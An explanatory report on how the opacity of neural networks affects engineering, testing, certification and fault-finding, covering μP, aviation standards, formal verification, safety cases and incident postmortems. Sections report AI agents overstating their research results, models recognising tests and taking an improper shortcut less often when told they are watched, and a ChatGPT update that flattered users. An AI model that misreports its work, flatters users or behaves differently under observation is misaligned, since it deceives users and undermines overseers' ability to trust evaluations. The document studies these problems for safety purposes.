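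Better understanding might have saved some of that time. Two engineers who joined Schuster in autumn 2015 needed two months just to reproduce the earlier results on new software. The original researcher could not always help them, and Schuster told Lewis-Kraus that the people who had made some of the choices "didn't know themselves why they worked". The team ran hundreds of experiments before it knew it could stop training after a week. At one point a model began dropping every number from the sentences it translated, for no apparent reason.

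Relying on scores also led Wu and colleagues to work on at least one step they ended up not using. They added a second stage of training, about three days long, to raise the BLEU score directly. For English to French, it raised a single network's score by almost a point. But human raters gave combinations of eight networks 4.44 with this stage and 4.46 without it, so the team left it out of the production system.

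Google could work this way partly because it had so much hardware. When Schuster asked for 2,000 more graphics processors, he had them ten days later. In February the system took ten seconds to translate a ten-word sentence, so the team also used Google's new AI chips. A company without those resources would have had to run fewer experiments, and each wrong guess would have used a larger share of its hardware.

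The change to neural translation made the code much smaller, at least in comparable public software. *OpenNMT* (2017), which describes a free toolkit for neural translation, reports that the toolkit has about 4,000 lines of code, while Moses, a free toolkit for the older method, has more than 100,000. The comparison slightly overstates the difference, because the neural toolkit relies on a separate library for the underlying mathematics. Still, a newcomer could plausibly read all 4,000 lines in a few days, and would then understand how to train a translator but not why it translates a particular sentence badly.

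### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht won the Test of Time Award at NIPS, the main machine learning conference, for an earlier paper. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy because researchers increasingly relied on tricks that worked well but that nobody could explain. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong.

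LeCun argued in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. He said that researchers neglected neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks worked well in practice, because they preferred methods with a mathematical guarantee that training would succeed.

That decade is probably the best evidence that demanding theory can slow engineering down, but it does not answer Rahimi. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht (2017) wrote that they did not want the field to innovate more slowly, and that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments, in which researchers change one thing at a time and find out what it does, instead of trying things until a score goes up. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi added that the problem was one of teaching. LeCun had run more experiments than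 almost anyone and had presumably developed good instincts, but a newcomer can't learn from instincts that nobody has written down.

One of Rahimi's own examples unintentionally supports this point. He had told the audience about a model that stopped working after a small change in how the software rounded numbers. A colleague then found that the new rounding had changed one of the training method's settings from 0.999 to 1, which made the formula divide by zero. The failure was an ordinary software bug that looked mysterious until someone checked what the setting did.

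Rahimi and Recht also described how trial and error can slow a field down. Engineers adjust their networks until the standard training method works on them, so the designs that survive suit that method. A better method may then do worse on these networks, and researchers may discard it.

LeCun's historical examples are weaker than they look. The steam engine is the best of them. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, and Sadi Carnot did not publish the beginnings of thermodynamics until 1824. But Watt's improvement followed careful measurements of how much steam an existing engine wasted, which is close to what Rahimi was asking for. The later theory also gave engineers something that tinkering had not, a limit on the share of heat that any engine can turn into work:

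largest possible share = 1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side)

The temperatures are in kelvins, which count from absolute zero. With steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 40 °C, the limit is about 16%, however well the engine is built. With steam at 500 °C, it is about 60%. An engineer who knows the formula can stop refining the pistons and look for a way to use hotter steam. In the 1890s, Rudolf Diesel designed his engine starting from Carnot's theory. He could not build the ideal version, but the engine he built turned about a quarter of its fuel's energy into work, far more than the steam engines of the day.

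In LeCun's other examples, theory or systematic experiment came earlier than he implies. The telescope appeared in 1608, and by 1611 Johannes Kepler had worked out enough lens theory to propose a better design, which astronomers later adopted. The Wright brothers tested about 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel before their first powered flight. Radio came before information theory, but it depended on waves that James Clerk Maxwell had predicted in the 1860s, before anyone had produced them on purpose. Alan Turing described a general-purpose computer mathematically in 1936, years before engineers built an electronic one.

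History therefore supports LeCun's claim that engineers need not wait for a complete theory, but it gives little support to the idea that they worked without understanding or that theory added nothing when it came. The Windows on Theory blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) likens cryptography before its modern theory to alchemy. People made and used ciphers for centuries without being able to say precisely what would make one secure. They could check that the intended reader could decode a message, but that test didn't show whether an enemy could decode it too.

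### A theory that saved time

The best counterexample to the case for building first comes from machine learning. Before training a network, engineers have to choose settings such as the learning rate, or step size. They would like to find the best settings on a small network and copy them to a large one, but in the usual set-up this often fails. In one experiment in *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022), the best learning rate changed roughly tenfold as the network's width, the number of neurons in a layer, went from 256 to 8,192.

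A very small network shows why. Suppose it multiplies its input by n random weights u, multiplies each result by a second random weight v, and adds everything up. At the start, about half of the products are positive and half are negative, so they mostly cancel. A step of training then adds a little of each u to its matching v. This gives the output a new term:

step size × (u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²)

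The terms in this sum are squares, so they can't cancel. If the weights u have a typical size of 1, the sum is about 256 in a network of width 256 and about 8,192 in one of width 8,192. A step size that works for the narrow network therefore moves the wide network's output 32 times as far, and training may fail. An engineer could shrink every step to compensate, but the parts of a large network without this problem would then hardly learn.

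The solution is called the *maximal update parametrization*, or μP. It sets the starting size and learning rate of each kind of weight according to the width. In the small example, it divides the learning rate for the weights v by n, so the new term stays about the same size at any width. With μP, engineers can tune a much smaller version of a large model and copy the settings to the large one.

Yang and colleagues tested μP on BERT-large, a language model with 350 million weights. They tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million weights, using shorter training runs, and copied the best combination to BERT-large. Together, the 256 trials used about as much computation as training BERT-large once, and the resulting model outperformed the published version. When they copied settings from the small model without μP, training failed completely.

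The team also tuned a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights, using a model with 40 million. The tuning used only 7% as much computation as the main training run, and the finished model performed about as well as a published version twice its size. The performance comparison is imperfect because numerical problems forced the team to train its model with more precise arithmetic than the original. The team's retrained copy of the original also differed by mistake in one part of its design. The 7% figure is more reliable than the performance claim, since it depends only on how much computation the tuning used.

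The theory behind μP is far from complete. It explains why settings transfer between networks of different widths, but Yang and colleagues had only experimental evidence that they transfer to networks with more layers or longer training. The method doesn't cover the settings that stop a network from memorising its examples. The researchers also couldn't explain why a small model is big enough to reveal the best settings for a large one when it is still much worse at the task.

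Yet this partial theory replaced many trials that needed a lot of compute with ones that needed little. It improved people's understanding of training, but it is no easier to explain why a BERT-large tuned with μP gave a certain answer than it is for any other BERT-large. This fits well with the Bitter Lesson, because μP contains no human knowledge of language and reduces the compute needed to scale up a general method.

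Such a theory saves the most time when each trial takes a long time. A company whose training run takes two months can't try 50 learning rates, so it has a strong reason to predict how its settings will affect the run.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI progress has recently become much faster without a comparable advance in understanding. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the company's scores on a broad index of tests had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

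Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and is more confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year. But the estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included, and much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear right answers. Outsiders also can't fully check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster.

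Understanding has not doubled in the same way. Jacob Hilton's very low estimate of how much people understand about top models dates from the same autumn. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. So a company can speed up without first understanding its models. It is harder to say whether better theory would have made it faster still, since nobody has run that comparison.

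Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways to track how much of this research AI does. According to a Chinese news summary, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Humans had some involvement in all the measured work. Anthropic drew up a list of tasks from about 15,000 examples in its internal records. Claude then investigated how people did each task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. Because Claude was rating its own contribution, the growth since February is probably more informative than the exact percentage.

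### Who checks the work?

The more research AI does, the more work someone has to check. In October 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best agent achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and the agents' write-ups overstated their success.

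An AI agent that overstates its results can waste more time than one that honestly reports a failure, which lets a researcher move on at once. If the agent wrongly reports success, someone has to repeat the experiment to find out, or the team may build on the result and discover the mistake weeks later.

Benchmarks may hide the work of checking AI output because they usually mark answers automatically. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own capabilities index, met the standard the group expects of its employees. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

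People can read only a tiny part of what Anthropic's AI agents do. The agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, according to IT之家, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 before it took effect. Another monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. Reading every flagged transcript, at ten minutes each, would take more than 400 full-time staff.

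Under the formula for total time, longer testing can cancel out the time saved by making changes faster. Suppose AI cuts the time for each change from five days to one in the invented 106-day project with four rounds. The project then finishes 16 days sooner. But if the team needs seven days to test each change instead of three, because it no longer knows how the change works, the project takes 106 days again.

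Checking is much quicker when a computer can do it. In September 2026, an OpenAI model solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, and a computer verified the proof, so nobody had to understand how the model had found it. A new training method has no proof for a computer to verify. Owen and Bye could recognise the exaggerated claims because they already had a human method to compare them with. A company that asks its agents for something new has no such method, so it has to run the experiments again.

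## How can a system be tested and verified if nobody understands its workings?

Aircraft makers have long had to convince regulators that their software is safe before anyone flies with it. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011, assumes that people can understand the program line by line. Nobody can read a trained network that way, so its makers need other evidence that it works.

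### How aviation checks ordinary software

Suppose an aircraft needs an alarm for flying close to the ground with its wheels up. Engineers write this down as a requirement, refine it into detailed requirements, and a programmer then writes a line of code:

if height < 500 feet and wheels are up: sound the alarm

Reviewers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each line of code to the requirement that justifies it. A line without a requirement may do something nobody asked for, so the engineers have to explain or remove it.

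The engineers also write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercise. DO-178C sets five levels, from A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, to E, where a failure would not affect safety. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change its outcome by itself. For the alarm, that takes three tests: low with wheels up, high with wheels up, and low with wheels down. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 such tests, far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations.

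Suppose a network has to find the runway in a camera image. Engineers can still write the top-level requirement, such as how often the network must find the runway and in what weather, but not the detailed requirements. If they could say which patterns of pixels make up a runway, they wouldn't need to train a network. Thousands of example images have to take the place of the detailed requirements.

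Tracing fails as well, because no particular weights carry out "ignore shadows", so nobody can find an unwanted function by looking for code without a purpose. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committees writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, lists this loss of tracing among the main gaps in current certification.

Coverage tests don't work for neural networks because they are too easy to pass. The program mostly multiplies and adds, so a single image runs nearly every line. Some researchers have instead counted how many neurons the tests activate, but Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that test sets with higher neuron coverage detected fewer defects.

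Engineers can still use parts of the standard to check that the program multiplies correctly, finishes in time and gives the same output for the same input. These checks can show that the aircraft runs the network faithfully, but not whether the network is good at finding runways.

### How much can testing prove?

A system that nobody understands can still be tested by observing its behaviour. Doboszewski and Elder, who defended opaque methods in black hole imaging, point out that scientists have often come to trust instruments without understanding how they work. On this view, a method is reliable if it consistently gives the right outputs under specified conditions. A good record deserves more trust when it is based on more tests.

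Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of uses. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. (Here n is the number of tests, not the number of rounds in the formula for total time.) To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n tests without a failure, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

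n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n tests without a failure, statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on its failure rate, because a system with a higher failure rate would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million at this confidence level takes about three million tests without a failure.

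| Tests with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

The last row matters for aviation because regulators expect a catastrophic failure of a system on a large airliner to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. A single test rig would need roughly 340,000 years to run for three billion hours. Aviation therefore relies on requirements and tracing even for ordinary software. A network that can't be traced lacks the evidence that was supposed to make up for the limits of testing.

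If one test fails, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the team needs 4.7 million tests to support the same claim, provided it doesn't change the system. If the team retrains the network to fix the failure, any of the weights may change, so it has to start counting tests again from zero.

Judging the answers may take longer than running the tests. If each test takes a minute and the team runs 1,000 at a time, three million tests take about two days. Deciding whether each answer was a failure, at a minute per answer, would take one person about 25 working years. An automatic grader is faster, but if it misses half of all failures, n tests with no detected failures support an upper bound of only 6/n on the failure rate.

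The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. A team could produce 3 million tests by writing 1,000 questions and rewording each one 3,000 times. If the wording makes little difference to the system, the team has learned about as much as it would from 1,000 tests, and the bound is 3 in 1,000 instead of one in a million.

The tests must also resemble real use. A system that passes every test will still fail about once in every 100 uses if 1% of real questions are of a type missing from the tests and it gets all of those wrong. The cancer detector that relied on a stray mark in its images would fail in this way at a hospital whose images lacked the mark. Companies that count test miles for driverless cars also need those miles to resemble real driving.

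### Models that recognise tests

Tests of a language model can differ from real use simply because the model may recognise that it is being tested, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to say which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of three large companies did better than that company's older ones.

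The exact scores depend on how researchers choose the real sessions. Li and colleagues found that every model they tried was more likely to judge sessions with Claude models to be real use, which could change the order of the rankings. Researchers have also found this ability with other methods. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of six models, scoring above 70% on the same scale.

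Recognising a test is a problem only if it changes how the model behaves. Anthropic checked for this in Claude Mythos 5.2 by applying interpretability tools to transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the results from the model's system card, the report that Anthropic publishes with each release. In 43% of the transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. The figure was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. These figures are approximate because another AI model assigned the scores. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic did not say how the choices changed, or by how much.

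A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of the same model, a task with an improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task measured agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and telling a model about a test is different from the model working it out. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested.

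If a company's tests have a gap like Fable 5.2's, running more of them will not close it. A million runs with the announcement would estimate the 7% very precisely but would not reveal the 34%. The error can also go the other way. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave worse in a test because it believes its actions there have no real consequences.

Distrust of the tests can delay approval, because reviewers have little else to go on. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

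Interpretability may make some of this evidence more reliable. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they then got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. They knew how its behaviour differed because they had trained it that way, whereas the developers of a commercial model would have to find out whether it behaved differently during tests at all.

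### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification avoids the problem of choosing tests, because a proof covers every input in a defined set. An early success involved ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. Its designers trained 45 small networks to replace a table of advice that took up more than two gigabytes. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five options: do nothing, turn weakly left, turn weakly right, turn strongly left, or turn strongly right.

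In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, a method that could prove properties of these networks. One property was that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within certain distances and speeds, the network will advise some action.

A much smaller network shows how such a proof works. It has one input x, which can be anything from 0 to 2, and two neurons:

a = max(0, x)

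b = max(0, x − 1)

output = a − b

The aim is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. A quick method is to find limits for each neuron separately. Since a is at most 2 and b is at least 0, this shows only that the output is at most 2. But a can be 2 only when x is 2, and then b is 1. The proof therefore has to consider two cases. If x is 1 or less, b is 0 and the output equals x, so it is at most 1. If x is more than 1, the output is x − (x − 1), which is exactly 1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many possible inputs, so the output never exceeds 1.

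Verification is difficult because there are so many cases. Each neuron of this kind can be on or off, so the 300 in each ACAS Xu network allow up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. Reluplex could rule out huge numbers of combinations at once, but some properties still took many hours to check. Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case. Reluplex did find an input that violated one of the properties, which was a practical benefit.

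Researchers now compare their tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest one, which gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one. The problems still included the ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 weights each. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million weights, though a tool could run out of time on it and score nothing.

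AI is also making the tools quicker to build. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, built most of the second-placed tool, vibecheck, over two months. Vibecheck finished ahead of tools that research groups had developed over many years.

The language model Qwen3-32B is about 230 times as large as the biggest network in the competition, and size isn't the only obstacle to verifying it. A typical competition problem is to prove that small changes to one particular image can't change the network's answer. The proof covers only slight variations of that image, whereas a language model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens can receive about 10^518 different prompts of 100 tokens. Nobody can write "never gives a patient dangerous advice" as a mathematical condition on the output, either. Until this year, the competition's standard format couldn't express properties that compare two runs of the same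 network.

A proof may also be about a slightly different network from the one people use, because most proofs treat numbers as exact, while computers round them. In earlier years, the competition allowed a small tolerance for rounding. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then prove a property while another found a counterexample valid only within the tolerance, and both answers could count as correct. The 2026 rules removed the tolerance on inputs, but borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

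### How understanding can shorten a proof

The proof for the two-neuron network was short because it used a fact about how the network works, namely that above 1, b cancels any further growth in a. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested whether such facts can also shorten proofs about transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The study used tiny, single-layer transformers that had learned to pick the largest number in a short list.

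The simplest way to prove how accurate such a model is would be to run it on every possible input. With four numbers that can each take 64 values, there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, lists. But the researchers had studied how the model worked and found that it gives most attention to the largest number and copies that to the output. An error is likely only if some smaller number gets too much attention. A proof can therefore cover the worst case for each combination of the largest number, the last number and a distracting smaller number, which leaves roughly 64^3, or about 262,000, combinations. With 20 numbers, there would be about 10^36 lists, far too many to run, while the number of cases in the shorter proof grows much more slowly.

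Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and proofs based on more faithful explanations of what the model did guaranteed higher accuracy. The shortest proofs tended to guarantee lower accuracy because they skipped more details.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how this can also be used to grade explanations. A program takes the model's weights and an explanation, and returns an accuracy the model is guaranteed to reach. If the explanation is wrong or leaves out something important, the guarantee will be weak or the program will take a long time. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) used this method on small networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. With their new explanation, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, about three times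 faster than running every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from the explanations earlier researchers had published.

The main obstacle to proving things about larger models is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Any explanation of a model leaves out small effects that follow no obvious pattern, and a proof has to cover the worst case, in which they all add up. Suppose an explanation has 20 steps, and each could be wrong by 0.1 in either direction. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.45. A proof has to allow for a total of 2, in case every error goes the same way. In a model with many layers, this allowance can easily become so large that the proof guarantees nothing.

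Gross and colleagues suggest settling for guarantees about the typical case instead. The Alignment Research Center hopes to make failure estimates of this kind, which could be very useful but would not be proofs.

Nobody has yet saved engineering time this way. A computer can run a model on 16.8 million short lists much faster than researchers can work out how the model functions. Gross and colleagues also couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying the number by much, and they learned nothing fundamentally new about the model from the proofs. With a good enough explanation, the approach would save time on a model with too many inputs to run, but people find those models the hardest to explain.

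### Where aviation certification stands

Aviation authorities have moved ahead without such proofs, but slowly. The planned standard is called ARP6983 at SAE International in the United States and ED-324 at EUROCAE in Europe. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee |
| April 2021 | SAE publishes the committee's statement of concerns |
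| December 2021 | The European regulator, EASA, publishes its first guidance on machine learning |
| July 2024 | The US regulator, the FAA, publishes a roadmap for AI safety |
| December 2024 | The committee publishes a list of agreed terms |
| April 2025 | SAE's first ballot on the draft standard ends, with about 1,800 comments |
| November 2025 | EASA proposes its first detailed rules on trustworthy AI |
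| June 2026 | Earlier target date for the standard |
| 31 December 2026 | Current target date |
| June 2027 | Target for supporting documents, including example uses |

The draft replaces the tracing of code with requirements for the network's performance, the quality of its data and the process of building it, so nobody has to explain the weights. In exchange, the first edition covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before installation. As SAE International & EUROCAE explained in August 2025, engineers can't use it if their safety analysis calls for anything stricter than Level C, which excludes any network whose failure could bring down the aircraft.

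Opacity may not explain the seven years, although the committee did start from the problem that people can't understand or trace a network's design. Aviation standards take a long time anyway. RTCA and EUROCAE needed more than six years, from 2005 to 2011, to produce DO-178C, which dealt with ordinary software and had an earlier edition to build on. The limit at Level C is better evidence that opacity matters, because even when the standard comes out, the most safety-critical uses will still have no agreed route to approval.

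### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring them from offshore oil and gas operators after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The operator has to state what could go wrong, claim that the risk is acceptable, and support each claim with evidence that a regulator can challenge. Safety cases suit AI because the evidence can come from many sources, none of which has to fully explain the system.

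Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has much the same form. Its section on misaligned models makes eight main claims, including that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report supports this with four claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. Other claims concern whether monitoring and security would prevent a catastrophe even if a model were misaligned.

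Four lines of evidence are much stronger than one only if they can fail separately. Suppose each has a 20% chance of missing a serious problem. If they are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.2^4, or 0.16%. If they share a weakness, that chance could be as high as 20%. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, could be such a weakness for any evidence that comes from observing models in tests. Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its argument.

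Outsiders can look for shared weaknesses, but they need time and access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part of the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

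New evidence can also weaken a safety case after a company has written it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, whereas the company previously rated it very low. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

Interpretability could add evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. Suppose reviewers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and a model with the fault would still pass the behavioural tests 90% of the time. If the model passes, the chance of a fault falls only to about 9%. If the reviewers also use an interpretability tool that detects half of such faults and never raises a false alarm, and it finds nothing, the chance falls to just under 5%. They would therefore learn much more from the tool than from the tests, even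 though it misses half of the faults.

Reviewers can rely on that figure only if somebody has measured how often the tool misses a fault. Researchers can measure this by training models with known faults and checking how many the tool finds. But a fault that arose by accident may look quite different inside the model from one that researchers planted, and the tool may miss it far more often than half the time.

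## How long do faults take to trace, and do interpretability tools shorten the search?

Once a test or a complaint reveals a fault, someone has to find its cause. In ordinary software, an engineer who knows that an old version worked can find the change that broke it by testing the version midway between the old one and the new one, discarding the half of the changes that can't contain the mistake, and repeating. With 1,000 changes, ten tests are enough. This works because each version takes only minutes to build and because a single change usually caused the fault. With a trained network, building a halfway version may require another training run, and several changes acting together may have caused the fault.

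### Why faults are hard to localise

Sculley and colleagues (2015), a group at Google, summed up the difficulty in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* with the phrase "changing anything changes everything". Even a tiny model can show what they meant. Suppose a taxi company trains one to predict how long a trip will take, in a city with about two traffic lights per kilometre:

minutes = 1.5 × kilometres + 0.5 × traffic lights

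The data on traffic lights turns out to be unreliable, so the team drops it and retrains. The model becomes roughly:

minutes = 2.5 × kilometres

Nobody changed the distance data, but the weight on distance has risen by two thirds because it now also accounts for the effect of the lights. The predictions are still about right on average. However, for 20 kilometres of motorway with no lights, the old model predicted 30 minutes and the new one predicts 50. An engineer investigating complaints about motorway trips will find nothing wrong with the distance data. In a network with billions of weights, a change to the data can shift nearly all of them, so comparing the weights before and after doesn't show which shifts matter.

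*Technical debt* is the extra work that a shortcut taken now will create later. Costa (2026) summarizes research on this debt in *The Deployment Wall* and explains that it grows if nobody fixes the shortcut. Sculley and colleagues showed that the model's own code is a small part of a working system, most of which collects data, serves answers and monitors the results. Debt also builds up through "undeclared consumers", other systems that use a model's outputs without its owners knowing. When the owners improve the model, another team's product may break, and that team will probably search its own code first.

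A bad answer can therefore come from the trained model or from the software around it. The model's opacity makes only the model's own faults harder to trace, since people wrote the surrounding software and can read it. But a user sees a bad answer either way, and the engineers may not know at first where the fault is.

### Three searches

OpenAI and Anthropic have published unusually detailed accounts of three searches for faults. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) covers the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers a month of problems with Claude that summer, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) covers a strange verbal habit.

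| | Flattery | Poor answers from Claude | Goblins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 24–25 April 2025 | 5, 25 and 26 August 2025 | By November 2025 |
| Noticed | By 27 April | First complaints in early August, investigation in late August | November 2025 |
| Cause found | Only suspected by 2 May | By 12 September | Around March 2026 |
| Main fix | 28–29 April | 2–16 September | March 2026, too late for the next model |
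| Location | Model | Surrounding software | Model |

OpenAI fixed the flattery before it knew the cause. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. By the following Friday, it had still identified only possible causes. The update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal (a score that training uses to make some answers more likely) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

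A team could train and test every combination of changes to be sure which one caused the fault. Three changes allow eight combinations, but ten allow 1,024. Going back to the old version is much quicker but loses the update's improvements, so a team that wants to keep them has to find the cause eventually.

Better diagnosis would not have prevented the release. OpenAI had no test for flattery, and the users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

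Anthropic's three faults were all in the software that runs Claude. A routing mistake sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for very long documents. A faulty setting occasionally made the model produce the wrong characters, such as Thai in reply to an English question. New code for choosing the next token exposed a bug in the *compiler*, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip.

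The routing mistake was hard to notice because it was rare. It affected about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of correctly routed requests get poor answers, compared with 20% of misrouted ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall share of poor answers would rise from 5% to 5.12%. Anthropic would have to grade about half a million answers from before the mistake, and as many from after it began, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With 16% misrouted, the share would rise to 7.4%, and about 1,600 answers from each period would be enough.

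In December 2024, engineers noticed that Google's AI chips sometimes dropped the most likely next token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to a mismatch in how different steps rounded numbers, fixed it, and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding the compiler bug, which was in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. This bug came and went depending on which operations ran before it, and even on whether engineers had their debugging tools on.

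They eventually settled the matter by writing a short program that gave wrong results on the AI chips and right ones on an ordinary processor, which they shared with the compiler's engineers. Nobody can isolate a model's tendency to flatter with a short program like this.

The model made these software faults harder to find. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the problem barely showed up in Anthropic's tests, and early complaints looked like the usual variation in user reports. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, lists the causes as identified on 12 September and the incident as closed on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

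The fault that took longest to trace began with GPT-5.1, when OpenAI's models started to mention goblins and gremlins increasingly often in their metaphors. In November 2025, a safety researcher who had come across a few examples asked for the words to be included in a check of the model's verbal habits. "Goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers since GPT-5.1's launch. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming, and began a closer analysis only after the habit became much more obvious with GPT-5.4.

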